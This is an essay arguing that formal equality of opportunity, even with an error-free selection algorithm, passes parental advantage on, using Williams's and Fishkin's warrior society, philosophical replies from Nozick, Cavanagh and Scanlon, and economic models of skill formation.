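# Why formal equal opportunity fails when advantages in upbringing come before algorithmic selection

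## The warrior society and the argument drawn from it

Equality of opportunity is a political ideal about who gets the jobs, offices, ranks and university places that more people want than can have. Its supporters can accept that some positions are better than others, but they object to caste, where children take the place their parents had. The philosopher Richard Arneson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* that they want everyone to compete for these positions on equal terms. They disagree about which terms are equal.

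The most modest answer is formal equality of opportunity. It requires that positions be open to all and that the selector (the person, institution or algorithm that decides who gets a scarce place) judge applicants only on qualities relevant to the position. An employer may not reject someone because of who their father is or the colour of their skin, but owes applicants nothing for what happened to them before they applied.

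Before people apply, though, some have eaten better as children, had better teachers, practised more, and heard more often that they are good at something. Philosophers have asked since at least 1962 what an open competition is worth when the competitors are so differently prepared. The question now matters beyond philosophy because software does much of the choosing. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. Much of the criticism of such software concerns bias and error, but the older argument applies even to software with neither fault. If advantaged parents can give their children a better start, a selector that always picks the best performers will mostly pick those children.

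### Williams's warriors

The argument begins with the British philosopher Bernard Williams's essay "The Idea of Equality", first published in 1962 and collected in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005). Williams held that equality of opportunity requires a society to distribute a scarce good on grounds that people from all sections of society have an equal chance of satisfying. He added this requirement because he found two weaker definitions inadequate. The first requires only that the grounds exclude no section of the people in advance, but every test excludes somebody. A test of ability excludes the less able just as a fee excludes the poor. The second counts only inappropriate grounds as exclusion. Under that definition, anyone who sincerely thinks wealth an appropriate ground for a place at a good school could call a school for the rich an example of equal opportunity, which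 Williams thought absurd.

He used an imaginary society to show what the extra demand comes to. Its warriors enjoy great prestige, and their duties take great physical strength. They used to come only from certain wealthy families. Egalitarian reformers get the rule changed, and a suitable competition now picks warriors from the whole population. The wealthy families go on supplying virtually all of them, because everyone else is so poor, and so undernourished, that they are weaker. (Retellings often make it all of them. Williams's "virtually" leaves room for the odd strong child from a poor home, whose success would change nothing in the argument.)

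The reformers complain that they have not achieved equality of opportunity. The wealthy answer that they have. They say the contest excludes people for being weak, not for being poor, and "it is unfortunate that those who are poor are also weak".

Williams expected most people to find this answer feeble, even cynical, because everyone in the story knows that poverty causes undernourishment and that undernourishment causes weakness. Everyone also supposes that something could be done about the distribution of wealth, within whatever limits the economy sets. People who know all this and still talk of bad luck are not being candid. Williams's objection depends on both the known cause and the possible remedy. If the poor were weak for some reason that nobody could alter, the wealthy would have a much better case. Williams kept the condition that the disadvantage can be altered when he generalised.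 On his account, a system falls short of equal opportunity if the good goes disproportionately to some sections of society and the losing sections suffer from a disadvantage that further reform could remove.

Williams thought the British eleven-plus failed this test. Children sat this examination at about eleven, and it decided who went to academically selective grammar schools. Children from professional homes did better at it than children from working-class homes. Williams wrote that he had every reason to suppose that the gap came "in good part" from environment. This is looser evidence than in the fable, since it is a supposition about only part of the gap. He illustrated the point with two children, Smith and Jones. Giving both the same paper at eleven compares Smith as good conditions have shaped him with Jones as bad but curable conditions have shaped him. Williams counted those conditions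 as something done to the boys rather than as part of who they are.

### A contest at sixteen, and an algorithm to judge it

The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin used a slightly changed version of the warrior society as a leading example in his book *Bottlenecks*. In *What is equal opportunity?*, a blog post that quotes the book, Fishkin (2014) describes a society with two hereditary castes, warriors and non-warriors. The warriors get all the prestige and everything else worth having. Reformers replace inheritance with a fair athletic contest for a fixed number of places, open to sixteen-year-olds of any background. The warriors' children win because they are healthier, stronger and more confident, and have in effect been training for the contest all their lives.

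In Williams's story, the poor lack enough food, and a reformer might hope to close the gap by providing it. Fishkin's change matters because the warriors' children now also have something extra, which their parents can keep adding to. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes how parents could buy a new advantage after each reform. If every child has enough to eat, the schools of the wealthy may still teach agility and swordsmanship. If all schools then offer those classes, wealthy families may hire private sword tutors.

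In Fishkin's version, winning the contest also equips the winners' children to win it, because warriors receive the good things for being warriors. Williams's leading families were already wealthy, and their strength came from that wealth.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) adds an algorithm to the example. Every sixteen-year-old competes for several days in tests of athletic ability, endurance, bravery and battlefield strategy, and the algorithm uses the results to decide who becomes a warrior, considering only features relevant to success in battle. The warriors' children still do better, for the same reasons as before.

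The makers of such an algorithm start with records of past cases. Each record holds some facts about a person at the time of selection, such as a sprint time or a score for tactics, and how that person later performed. A program searches for the rule that predicts later performance from those facts with the least error over all the records, which is the "learning" in machine learning. The makers then use the rule to predict how each new applicant will perform. The selector takes the applicants with the highest predictions until the places run out, or takes everyone above some cut-off.

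Real systems can be cruder. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company whose customers sent it job applicants to play online games measuring traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each job, the company trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in that role from random profiles in its database. Applicants were scored from 0 to 1, and the algorithm recommended those above 0.5, about 58% of applicants for the average position. The others had little chance of an interview, because positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. Such a score measures resemblance to current staff, which may or may not predict good performance. In a warrior society, it would favor applicants who resemble the present warriors.

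The argument needs an algorithm whose predictions are right. Jain and colleagues point out that coaching may raise a warrior child's test scores more than it raises the child's ability to fight. Overrating coached children in this way would be an ordinary error that a better test could correct. Past records might also mislead the algorithm, since at first nearly all of them would describe warriors' children. Suppose that all such errors are removed, that the records contain nothing about caste or parents, and that every child with the same results gets the same score. A fast sprint still counts the same whether it comes from a gifted child who trained alone or an average one who had ten years of good food and coaching. On average, the warriors' children really are better fighters at sixteen.

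### The argument in six steps

Two terms help in stating what is supposed to follow. *Developed ability* is what a person can actually do at the moment of selection, whatever produced it. A *developmental opportunity* is a chance to build abilities, through food, teaching, coaching, practice or encouragement, as distinct from a chance to be selected. The argument then runs:

1. Selection rewards developed ability.
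2. Developed ability depends on earlier developmental opportunities, and these follow the position of a child's parents.
3. Accurate selection therefore passes parental advantage on.
4. Winning brings further opportunities, for the winner and for the winner's children.
5. A selector can meet every formal fairness criterion while this happens.
6. Equal opportunity worth the name requires that birth not settle the result.

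The conclusion is that a society can have formal equality of opportunity, and a selector who makes no mistakes, without having real equality of opportunity. Listing the steps in order does not prove them, and some are much easier to deny than others.

Selection clearly rewards developed ability, and up to a point this seems reasonable. On The Inequality Podcast (2025), Fishkin said that he would like his surgeon to be as skilled as possible and hoped the medical school had chosen with that in mind. He also granted that people who have had more developmental opportunities "really do have more developed talents". So the argument cannot depend on a suspicion that the contest is secretly rigged, and its defenders object to the contest even though they accept that the winners are more skilled.

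Hardly anyone denies that ability needs food and practice, but how closely these follow the parents' position is a matter of fact and degree. A sceptic might instead attribute the success of successful people's children to inherited talent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's current entry describes a society where the upper class has more native talent and marries within itself, so its children inherit both talent and social position. According to a review of *Bottlenecks* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Fishkin replies that heredity and environment cannot be separated in this way. A child whom adults call gifted may work harder, improve, and so attract more chances to improve. Even effort is therefore partly a result of other people's encouragement. If Fishkin is right, one cannot divide a sixteen-year-old's ability into a portion from birth and a portion from upbringing, though this does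 not establish how large the differences between families are.

If the first two premises hold, the third follows, and greater accuracy makes the problem worse. A selector who drew lots would pass on no parental advantage, and one who judged carelessly, with errors that favoured nobody, would let in some less prepared children by accident. A selector who judges perfectly reproduces whatever differences exist at the moment of selection, so how much advantage gets through depends on how big those differences are. In the fable they are overwhelming, which is why virtually all the winners come from the same families.

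The fourth premise concerns what happens after the contest. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) separates a "before" problem, that people turn privilege into qualifications ahead of a competition, from an "after" problem, that winners go on to collect more of what wins competitions. Someone who gets a job, for instance, also gets training and experience that help with the next one. This premise alone does not show that the same side will stay on top for good. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) models selection over generations by a college that admits the qualified first and treats two groups alike. Going to college raises the chance of being qualified afterwards, and the next generation starts from there. When college helped members of both groups equally, gaps between the groups opened by chance and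 closed again on average, sometimes slowly. The gaps became lasting only when the leading group got a small extra advantage from being in the lead. Warrior castes, with their food and coaches, presumably get a large one, but this does not establish whether real winners do.

The fifth premise concerns fairness criteria, which computer scientists use to check algorithms for unfairness. These are statistical conditions on how an algorithm's decisions relate to group membership and, in most cases, to true outcomes. One criterion, equalised odds, requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to, and that the same holds among unqualified applicants. If there are as many places as strong children, and the algorithm admits every strong child and no weak one, it satisfies equalised odds perfectly, even if nearly all the strong children have warriors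 for parents. Arif Khan and colleagues similarly write that formal equality of opportunity, the ideal behind such tests, is "completely satisfied" in the warrior society. The premise needs the word "formal" because a criterion that required equal selection rates for the two castes, whatever their strength, would not be met.

The last premise is a claim about value, so data cannot show whether it is true. It also depends heavily on what it means for birth to "settle" the result. Arneson imagines the society making amends, with food supplements for the hungry, scholarships to military academies for poor children, and coaches sent to every village. At some point, he writes, the complaint that only the wealthy have a chance "begins to sound hollow". Yet wealthy parents can still hire fencing and jousting tutors, and their children still have better odds. Someone who asks only that everyone have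 a decent chance will say that birth no longer settles the result. John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity is stricter. It requires that people with equal talent and equal willingness to use it have equal prospects, whatever their class of origin, and the society still fails to meet it.

Williams leaned toward the strict reading. He imagined a brain operation that could remove inherited differences in ability, but that only the rich could afford for their children. He saw no obvious way to avoid concluding that poorer children would then lack equal opportunity, because they had no way to be rid of their genes. Most people already accept the premise on the loose reading, where it counts against the warrior society but perhaps not many actual ones. On the strict reading, it counts against nearly every society in which parents raise their own children, and many people will see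 that as a reason to reject it.

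## Whether an open contest is already equal opportunity

The wealthy families in Williams's story tell the reformers that their society already has equality of opportunity, and on one common definition they are right. The argument's last premise, that birth must not settle the result if equal opportunity is to be worth the name, therefore needs a defence against people who think an open and honest contest is enough. Some of this disagreement is real, and some arises because people use "equal opportunity" to mean two different things.

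Gideon Elford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of equality of opportunity. It can be a constraint on which facts selectors may consider when they hand out places, or an ideal for a whole society about what may affect how well people do in life. The judges of the warrior contest fully obey the constraint, but their society is nowhere near the ideal. Elford also imagines a society of several racial groups in which employers discriminate against all of them, but in a pattern that happens to balance, so that nobody's overall chances are lower than anyone else's. Selectors there break the constraint even though prospects are equal. Anyone who still objects to the discrimination must value fair selection for something besides its effect on life chances.

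### From open doors to equal luck

Philosophers disagree about which influences on success make opportunities unequal, and Elford arranges their conceptions roughly by how many influences each one counts.

The least demanding conception of equal opportunity requires only that no law or threat keep anyone out. The warrior society fails this test while the rank is hereditary and passes it once the reformers change the rule. Slightly fuller versions also require selectors to publicise the competition and forbid tricks that exclude people without naming them. Elford's example is the American "grandfather clause", which let people vote only if their grandfathers had voted and so kept out Black citizens.

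Non-discrimination goes a little further. Selectors may not favour or reject applicants for their race, sex, religion or family ties. The warrior judges meet this standard if they ignore who a child's parents are. But the political philosopher Clare Chambers (2006) points out in *Each Outcome is Another Opportunity* that an employer who meets it may still prefer the applicant in the expensive suit, even though the suit does not help anyone do the job.

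Under selection of the best qualified, which Rawls called careers open to talents, the suit no longer counts. Selection depends only on what makes someone better at the job, however they acquired it. Chambers gives the example of a boy who learned Latin and Greek at a private school and will do better in a classics degree than an equally intelligent boy whose state school taught neither. Sword lessons give the same kind of advantage in the warrior contest. Selecting the best qualified, together with open entry, is formal equality of opportunity, which the reformed warrior contest achieves. Arneson remarked in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that even an autocracy could satisfy the formal ideal if anyone could apply to be autocrat and the fittest applicant got the post. The formal ideal doesn't specify which positions should exist or how much should go with them, so it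 gives the non-warriors no ground for complaining that the warriors get everything worth having.

Fishkin adds a conception called "formal-plus", for contests whose test misjudges a group. Suppose non-warriors who score 60 go on to fight as well as warriors' children who score 70, because coaching has raised the second group's scores more than their skill. Under formal-plus, the judges should give the non-warriors ten extra points. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) quotes Fishkin, who calls these "compensatory bonus points" and explains that they serve only to predict more accurately who will fight best.

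Their own example is the SAT, the American college entrance test, which they believe overrates students who can afford a lot of preparation and underrates students who cannot. They show the gap in maths scores between racial groups, but an accurate test would also produce a gap if the groups had had unequal schooling. To find out whether the test is inaccurate, one has to check whether students with the same score go on to do equally well at college. If the warrior test is accurate, as Fishkin stipulates, formal-plus does not help the non-warriors.

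Rawls's fair equality of opportunity is the first of these conceptions that the warrior contest fails. It requires selectors to choose on merit, and it holds as an ideal for society that class of origin should not affect the prospects of equally talented and willing people. The warrior society selects on merit but does not meet this ideal.

Rawls's principle has its own problems. It concerns class, and Elford imagines a society with equal state schools where some families, spread randomly across all classes, invest heavily in their children. The other children seem to have the same complaint as the non-warriors, but the principle, as worded, does not cover them. It is also unclear what "talent" means. If it means developed ability, then class has already shaped it, and the warriors' children deserve their places. If it means native talent, nobody knows how to measure it, and selecting on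 it would be odd because, as Elford observes, a tall, athletic person who has never played basketball is hardly well qualified for the team.

Perhaps the two halves of the principle need different meanings. Society would have to give equal prospects to people of equal native talent, and selectors would choose on developed ability, which in such a society would no longer vary with class. The puzzle would then arise only where society has not provided those equal prospects, which includes every case that matters here. Willingness to compete raises a similar problem, because a child may never want to be a warrior if nobody like him has ever been one. Arneson objects that Rawls's principle is too weak. *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* replies that, correctly read, the principle does apply to stunted ambition.

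Luck egalitarians go further and hold that only people's responsible choices may make some better off than others. They rely on Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, the outcome of gambles a person could have declined, and brute luck, which is all other luck. Losing money on a share one chose to buy is bad option luck, while being born to poor parents or with little muscle is bad brute luck. Fishkin's warrior society fails this test even if every child gets identical food and training, because naturally weak children still lose. However, luck egalitarians usually care about how whole lives go, so they could accept unequal chances of becoming a warrior if people who had no such chance could live equally well in some other way, which is not possible in that society.

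### What "cannot be achieved" could mean

The reformers in the warrior example achieved formal equality of opportunity on the day they opened the contest and told the judges to consider only fighting ability, because the formal ideal makes no demands about childhood. People sometimes sum up the example by saying that formal equality of opportunity cannot be achieved where childhoods are so unequal, which is false if taken literally. But the sentence could be a loose way of making any of three other claims, which need different arguments.

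Williams wrote that the reformers' supposed equality of opportunity was "quite empty" unless someone made it more effective, and added that one might say it did not really exist. He compared it with a society where every citizen has the right to a fair trial but only moneyed and educated people can secure one. To insist there that everyone has the right, he wrote, "rings hollow to the point of cynicism". The comparison is imperfect because the poor citizen never gets a fair trial, whereas the judges do assess the weak child, and they measure him correctly before turning him down. Williams must also assume that having an opportunity means having some real prospect of success. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noted that people do not usually say someone lacks an opportunity merely because of limited strength or intelligence, and he proposed the word "access" for what such a person lacks. If the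 wealthy families insist on keeping the word "opportunity", the reformers can complain about unequal access instead.

Arif Khan and colleagues defend a different claim, that formal equality of opportunity cannot deliver what people value it for. They write that gains which follow privilege undermine the formal promise that selectors will reward only relevant skill. Strictly speaking, the warrior judges keep that promise, since they reward only skill. But many people take it to include a larger promise, that a person's start in life will not decide where they end up, and the judges cannot keep that one. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing in the London Review of Books (2002), says that people who talk of equal opportunity want their prospects to depend to some extent on their own choices and efforts, and resent a system that develops some people's potential and ignores other people's.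 He gives the example of a woman who knows that nobody paid half as much attention to her potential as to her brothers'. The warrior contest fails on both counts, because non-warriors' efforts make almost no difference to the result and nobody finds out what they might have become.

The argument's last premise needs this claim, which holds only for people who want these things. A reformer who wanted only to stop warriors from treating everyone else as born inferior could reasonably think the open contest had achieved much of that.

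The remaining claim is that a truly fair contest is impossible. Some who say this want more reform and others want less. Rawls conceded that a society can carry out his principle only imperfectly while the family exists in some form. Arif Khan and colleagues go further, arguing that where people have had unequal life chances, no contest can both reward past qualifications fairly and estimate future success accurately. They base this on theorems about fairness criteria, but the warrior contest is an exception, because a selector who never makes mistakes can do both. An ideal that nobody can reach may still be useful for ranking the societies that fall short of it. A warrior society that feeds all its children is closer to equal prospects than one that lets some go hungry, even if neither will ever get there. Opponents of equal opportunity are therefore wrong to treat the impossibility of a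 fair contest as a reason to drop the goal.

### The case for asking nothing more

The best-known reply to Williams is in the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick began with Williams's claim that illness is the proper ground for giving medical care, and asked why the purpose of an activity should bind the person who performs it. A barber may prefer customers he likes talking to or who tip well, and a gardener has no duty to go to the lawns that need him most. Nozick saw no reason why a doctor should be less free. He complained that Williams "looks only to questions of allocation" and ignored where the things to be allocated come from. Services are people's actions, and Nozick thought people may decide for themselves whom to serve.

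Nozick argued that one can equalise opportunity by making the favoured worse off or by paying to improve the chances of the rest, and that paying means taking money from people who are entitled to it. He also rejected the comparison of life with a race, which has a judge and a prize. In life, separate people give one another different things, and most care about what they get in return and very little about anybody's handicaps. He saw some force in the opposing view, because many employers would be equally happy with anyone who could do the job, and there the better-prepared applicant does stand in the way of the less prepared one. He asked whether it would be fairer to equip the second applicant too, if a magic wand could do it without taking anything from anyone. He answered with the example of his own marriage. His wife had chosen him over another suitor partly for his intelligence and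 looks, neither of which he had earned, but he thought that the rejected man had no legitimate complaint and that nobody owed him cosmetic surgery.

*Williams on Equality*, a set of course notes published by Pomona College, argues that Williams and Nozick are talking past each other, because Williams was asking what society should arrange and never said that each barber or doctor has a duty to serve the neediest. This only partly answers Nozick, who did consider that society might pay doctors to treat by need and asked why it must. The notes respond better to the suitor example, pointing out that society could not distribute love, or could do so only by causing extreme moral harm, whereas it could distribute food and sword lessons much more easily.

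Nozick's reply also fits the warrior society badly. Warriors get their rank through a public contest, not as a gift from a private owner. His theory protects holdings that people acquired justly, and it has a separate principle for rectifying past wrongs. In Fishkin's version, the warriors' advantages come from a rank that the law long reserved for their ancestors, so a follower of Nozick might well think some repayment is due. Nozick's reply is much stronger in a society where parents earned their money fairly and then spent it on tutors. Someone who accepts his account of property must then reject taxing those parents to pay for other children's tutors, however little real opportunity the contest gives those children.

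Matt Cavanagh's *Against Equality of Opportunity* (2002) makes an argument that does not depend on property rights. As Waldron explains it, Cavanagh thinks that believers in equal opportunity waver between two incompatible ideas, that jobs should go to the most deserving and that everyone should have an equal chance of getting them. Someone who knew the candidates only as numbers might say that you and Einstein have equal chances of winning the physics prize, but that stops being true once anyone learns about your abilities, which is the purpose of selection on merit. This argument works against a demand that everybody have the same chance whatever their talent, but not against Rawls, who compares people of equal talent from different classes.

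Cavanagh also doubts that fairness requires selection on merit. Suppose the owner of a small factory hires the first minimally qualified person who walks in. She may be running her business badly, but it is hard to say whom she has wronged. In his summary, quoted in the Oxford Philosophical Society's *Members Day, 2009*, meritocracy "might be rational, but cannot legitimately be imposed on people". He would still ban discrimination, which he thinks is wrong when it treats people with undeserved contempt. Louis Pojman objected in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that freedom to ignore merit may suit private firms but not public ones, where an official has no right to hire a brother-in-law over the best applicant. John Gray complained in The Independent that much of Cavanagh's book discusses jobs as if Britain's divided schools had not distorted people's opportunities long before they applied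 for one.

Gray's complaint is fair about the emphasis, but Cavanagh does endorse better state schooling, and he ends by calling for a society in which everyone can do something to improve their life. A boy too underfed to fight can do nothing to improve his life in a society that gives everything worth having to fighters. Cavanagh would therefore have to condemn the warrior society too, though not for its inequality. This makes him a less useful ally for the wealthy families than his title suggests. It also shows that one can hold the loose version of the last premise, which asks for a decent chance for everyone, without believing in equality.

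The philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards attacked the way people slide from a modest idea of equal opportunity to an extreme one. Chambers retells her story of the headmaster of a sought-after private boys' school who decides to offer equal opportunity. He first sees that he must admit girls, and then that he must select on academic ability alone and drop any requirement of cultural background. He next notices that the applicants had unequal upbringings, and wonders what each child would have been like if raised in another's home. Finally he notices that their genes are unequal too. Equal chances now seem to require that he admit everybody, draw lots or close the school, none of which he intended at the start.

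The story shows clearly that accepting the early steps does not commit anyone to the later ones. Someone can accept a rule against refusing girls without accepting a duty to undo the effects of upbringing. According to Elford, Radcliffe Richards thinks that the formal and meritocratic ideas do not imply each other either. Radcliffe Richards reasons in the same way about sex equality in *Only X%* (2014), arguing that John Stuart Mill's "principle of perfect equality" does not demand equal power and wealth for the sexes, and is incompatible with any principle that does. She does not conclude that present policies are as they should be.

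But the headmaster's predicament also depends on who is acting. He can admit girls and ignore accents by himself. When he tries to undo the effects of the children's upbringing, he is using one school's admissions to do work that belongs, if it belongs to anyone, to the whole society. His puzzlement is therefore a good reason not to make a selector responsible for the whole ideal, but a weaker reason for society to abandon it. Chambers adds that the supposedly absurd ending is close to what some egalitarians recommend. The philosopher Adam Swift, for example, argues against both private and selective schools.

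Many people who want only an open contest have no theory like these. They trust an impartial test more than they trust the people in charge. The blog Justice Everywhere quotes Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions and praised objective grading as "a metric for achievement that bigotry could not alter". Justice Everywhere rejects his inference that such admissions are at odds with merit. His point about tests still has force in a society where the selectors despise the applicants, because an occasional strong child from a poor home can beat the warriors' children in an open contest, which was impossible under the old rule.

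David Azerrad's *How Equal Should Opportunities Be?* (2016) makes a conservative case for stopping at an open contest. He traces unequal opportunities to the law, private discrimination, and the "birth lottery" of parents and surroundings. He thinks most Americans accept a government role against the first two. He argues that removing the effects of the birth lottery would require government to grow without limit, intrude on families, and take advantages away from children who have them. This is an objection to the strict version of the last premise, under which birth may make no difference at all. It is a much weaker objection to feeding the non-warriors, and Azerrad wants sound policies that expand opportunity for people born into hard circumstances.

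### What a selector owes the losers

The formalist view is most plausible as the view that selectors owe applicants only an honest judgement of their qualifications. One can accept this and still condemn the warrior society. In *Equality of Opportunity: A Normative Anatomy*, T. M. Scanlon imagines someone who complains of having less than others. He thinks a satisfactory answer must show that an institution producing inequalities of this kind is justified, that the procedure was fair, and that no wrong was involved in the complainant's lacking the qualifications to do better. The warrior judges can show that the procedure was fair, but they cannot show that the other two conditions are met, however carefully they measure strength. A losing child may have a very good complaint against the society that let him go hungry, even if he has none against the judges.

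Scanlon also argues that the fact that nobody earns their parents does not by itself make it wrong for rewards to follow parentage. An unearned quality does not justify a reward on its own, but there may be other good reasons for letting rewards follow it, as when high pay for a rare talent benefits everybody. Anyone who defends the last premise must therefore find something wrong besides the winners' luck. In the warrior society this is easy, because the poor are hungry and the society could feed them but does not. It is harder in a society where every child is healthy and well taught and some also have tutors.

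Others think a selector's duty depends on the state of society. Elford, citing the philosopher Matthew Clayton, describes a conditional view on which it is appropriate for universities to choose the best-qualified candidates only when all of them have had relevantly equal opportunities to become qualified. In a separate article, *Equality, Justice and Legitimacy in Selection* (2012), Clayton responds to philosophers who find it redundant or misdirected to appeal to equality when criticising discrimination, and defends the role of equality in such criticism. If the conditional view is right, the warrior judges cannot excuse themselves by pointing to the accuracy of their test. But they would know only that their usual method has lost its justification, not what to do instead, and the society presumably still needs defending. How serious this problem is depends on why selectors should choose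 the best candidates at all.

### Efficiency and reward for effort

One reason to select the best candidates is that they will do the work best. Scanlon justifies merit selection entirely by such benefits. In his view, talent does not inherently deserve reward, and a society may attach advantages to a position only because of the good that results when people with the right abilities fill it. If a position required no special skill, there would be no merit to select on, and fairness might require a lottery. This reason holds almost as well when candidates had unequal preparation, since a besieged city is safer with its best fighters defending it, however they became the best.

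Efficiency, however, is only a reason to give the strongest sixteen-year-olds the job. It doesn't justify also giving them all the prestige and everything else worth having, unless they would refuse to fight for less. Efficiency also matters before the contest. If a society leaves most of its children too hungry to compete, it loses some who would have been better warriors than the present winners. And when a position is mainly a chance to learn, the best choice may not be the applicant who performs best on the day. Elford suggests that a university might define the best-qualified mathematics applicant as the one who will be most able at the end of the course. An applicant from a poor school might be behind at eighteen and ahead at twenty-one, and a selector who cared only about efficiency would then have to choose that applicant.

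The other reason is that selection on merit rewards people who worked for it. Waldron's point about effort explains much of merit's appeal, because it offends people when hard work counts for nothing. But unequal preparation weakens this reason. Suppose two warriors' children have the same natural gifts, food and coaches, and one is faster because she got up earlier to train. Picking her rewards effort. Now compare her with a non-warrior's child who trained just as hard on one meal a day and finished well behind. She wins a place and he doesn't, though effort doesn't explain the difference between them. He may well have worked harder than most of the winners. A selector can measure fighting ability accurately without measuring effort. The economist John Roemer used the same observation to build a ranking method in which people compete only against others from similar circumstances.

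## How early opportunities build ability

The non-warrior's child who trained hard on one meal a day and lost has a complaint only if more food and better coaching would have made him a better fighter. Williams stipulates this in his story of the warrior society, but in real societies the claim that better opportunities build ability needs evidence. The argument's second premise is that developed ability depends on earlier developmental opportunities, and that children get these according to their parents' position. This premise would fail if rich parents pay for a great deal of coaching that does very little, or if nearly every family provides the things that build ability.

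### What counts as a developmental opportunity

Food and sword lessons are obvious developmental opportunities, but on The Inequality Podcast Fishkin also counted much smaller things, such as how parents speak with their children before they start school. A parent who loves a sport or plays an instrument gives a child an opportunity the neighbours' children may not get. After the family, he thought, the people who matter most are a child's friends and the friends' parents, because children learn from them what an adult can be.

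Steven Durlauf, the economist who hosts the podcast, described a doctor he knew who had grown up on a reservation. As a student, the man was doing very well in biochemistry at Arizona State University when a professor suggested medical school. He answered that he hadn't known Indians could be doctors. The professor arranged for him to meet a Native American physician, and he went on to earn a medical degree. He already had the ability and no rule barred him, but he might never have applied without the professor's help.

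Fishkin calls some of these chances developmental bottlenecks. Brookings' *Bottleneck 1*, a commentary on his book, quotes his definition of them as chances that people must pass through to develop abilities they will need on many of the paths their society offers. Learning to read is one in most countries.

### Layers, and the search for true merit

Fishkin refuses to divide ability into a part from birth and a part from upbringing because early opportunities build on one another. In a passage that Jain and colleagues quote, he calls everything we are and do "the product of layer upon layer of interaction between person and environment". By sixteen, a child has been shaped by thousands of exchanges with the people around her. Fishkin concludes that a selector cannot subtract a candidate's past advantages to find her true merit. He adds that nobody can have earned the earliest opportunities,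 because they come before a child has done anything worth rewarding.

The developmental scientists Cantor, Osher and colleagues (2017) take a similar view, drawing on developmental systems theory. The theory treats development as a continuing interaction between a person and the biological, psychological and social systems around them, and it rejects the usual division between genes and environment.

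Even when two causes can't be separated in a single case, their average effects can be measured across many cases. A farmer's harvest depends on both seed and rain, and since neither would produce anything without the other, it makes no sense to ask how many of this year's sacks came from each. But a farmer with many fields can irrigate half of them, chosen at random, and measure how much more the watered fields yield on average. In the same way, nobody can say what share of one sixteen-year-old's strength came from her dinners, but it is possible to find out how much stronger well-fed children are on average than similar children who went hungry.

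The effects of birth and teaching are inseparable only if they interact, so that how much good teaching helps depends on the child's natural gifts, and how much those gifts matter depends on the teaching. If birth gave a child ten points and teaching simply added five, a selector who knew both figures could subtract the five. The effects can be inseparable even if genes matter and some babies are more gifted than others.

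The second premise only has to be true on average. The reformers can show that more of the losing children would have won if their parents had been warriors, even though no single child can prove that he would have been one of them. The stronger claim matters when a selector hopes to avoid the problem by picking children for native talent, or for effort that doesn't depend on encouragement, because no test can measure either if Fishkin is right.

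### A model of how skill grows

Economists have put the layers into an equation. In Cunha and Heckman (2007), in *The Technology of Skill Formation*, childhood is a series of stages, and a child's skill at the next stage depends on three things:

θₜ₊₁ = fₜ(h, θₜ, Iₜ)

Here θₜ is the child's present stock of skills, from vocabulary to patience. Iₜ is investment, which includes whatever parents put into the child's skills at that stage as well as schooling. The term h stands for the parents' traits, such as their education and IQ. The function f has a subscript because the same input can do more at one age than at another. Since the same process produced the child's present skills from those of the previous stage, one can substitute backwards until skill at sixteen depends only on the child's starting point, the parents' traits and every investment up to that age.

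Two properties of the function matter most. *Self-productivity* means that more skill now produces more skill later (∂f/∂θ is positive). This includes effects of one skill on another. For example, a child who feels secure explores more and so learns more. *Dynamic complementarity* means that the skill a child already has makes the next investment more productive (∂²f/∂θ∂I is positive).

Suppose each lesson a child gets in a year raises his skill by a tenth of what it was at the start of that year. Smith and Jones, the boys in Williams's eleven-plus example, both start with a skill of 10. In the first year Smith gets two lessons and Jones none, so Smith ends on 12 and Jones on 10. In the second year a reformer gives each boy five lessons. Smith gains 6 points and reaches 18, while Jones gains 5 and reaches 15, so the gap grows from 2 points to 3 even though both boys got the same lessons that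 year.

Two of those three points are the lead Smith kept from before. The third arises because he gained more from the same lessons. *Dynamic Complementarity* (Heckman, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of extra gain as the product of three factors: how much the early investment achieved, how much of it lasted, and how much existing skill helps with later lessons. If Smith had forgotten half of what he learned before the second year began, he would have started on 11 and gained 5.5, and the extra gain would have been only half a point.

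Jones could still catch up, but he would need three extra lessons in the second year, eight instead of five. Two extra lessons in the first year would have kept him level. The rule also leaves out the parents' traits. If Smith gains another point a year at home from a parent who fights for a living, he reaches 13 and then 20.5, and the final gap is 5.5.

Under a different rule, in which each lesson adds one point to any child's skill, Smith would have finished on 17 and Jones on 15, so the gap would have stayed at 2. The second premise is true under both rules, because the boy with more lessons ends up with more skill either way, so it does not depend on dynamic complementarity. Complementarity does change how much is lost by waiting to invest. Cunha and Heckman argue that it creates a conflict between equality and efficiency for late investments, because teenagers who are already ahead gain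 more from them, but not for early investments.

### Whether lessons favour the child who is ahead

The second year of the Smith and Jones example assumes that earlier lessons make later ones work faster, and recent evidence supports this only in part. Heckman and colleagues tested the assumption with China REACH, a programme that began in 2015 with more than 1,500 small children in 111 villages of Huachi county, in one of the poorest parts of China. Home visitors with about as much schooling as the mothers came for an hour a week and showed caregivers how to help a child of that age learn. Children of the same age got the same lesson, but some had been babies when the programme started and others were already two. Children who reached a given lesson therefore differed in how many they had already had, only because of when they were born. The researchers used weekly assessments to see whether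 children with more earlier lessons learned later ones faster.

The early lessons made a difference for children of low and normal ability, but not for high-ability children, mostly because they had already mastered the material when each level began. As a result, the low-ability children partly closed the gap. This contradicts the example less than it seems to, since dynamic complementarity compares a child who had early lessons with a similar child who didn't, and the programme gave early lessons to slow learners who would otherwise have gone without. It does show that a lesson can be useless to the child who is furthest ahead.

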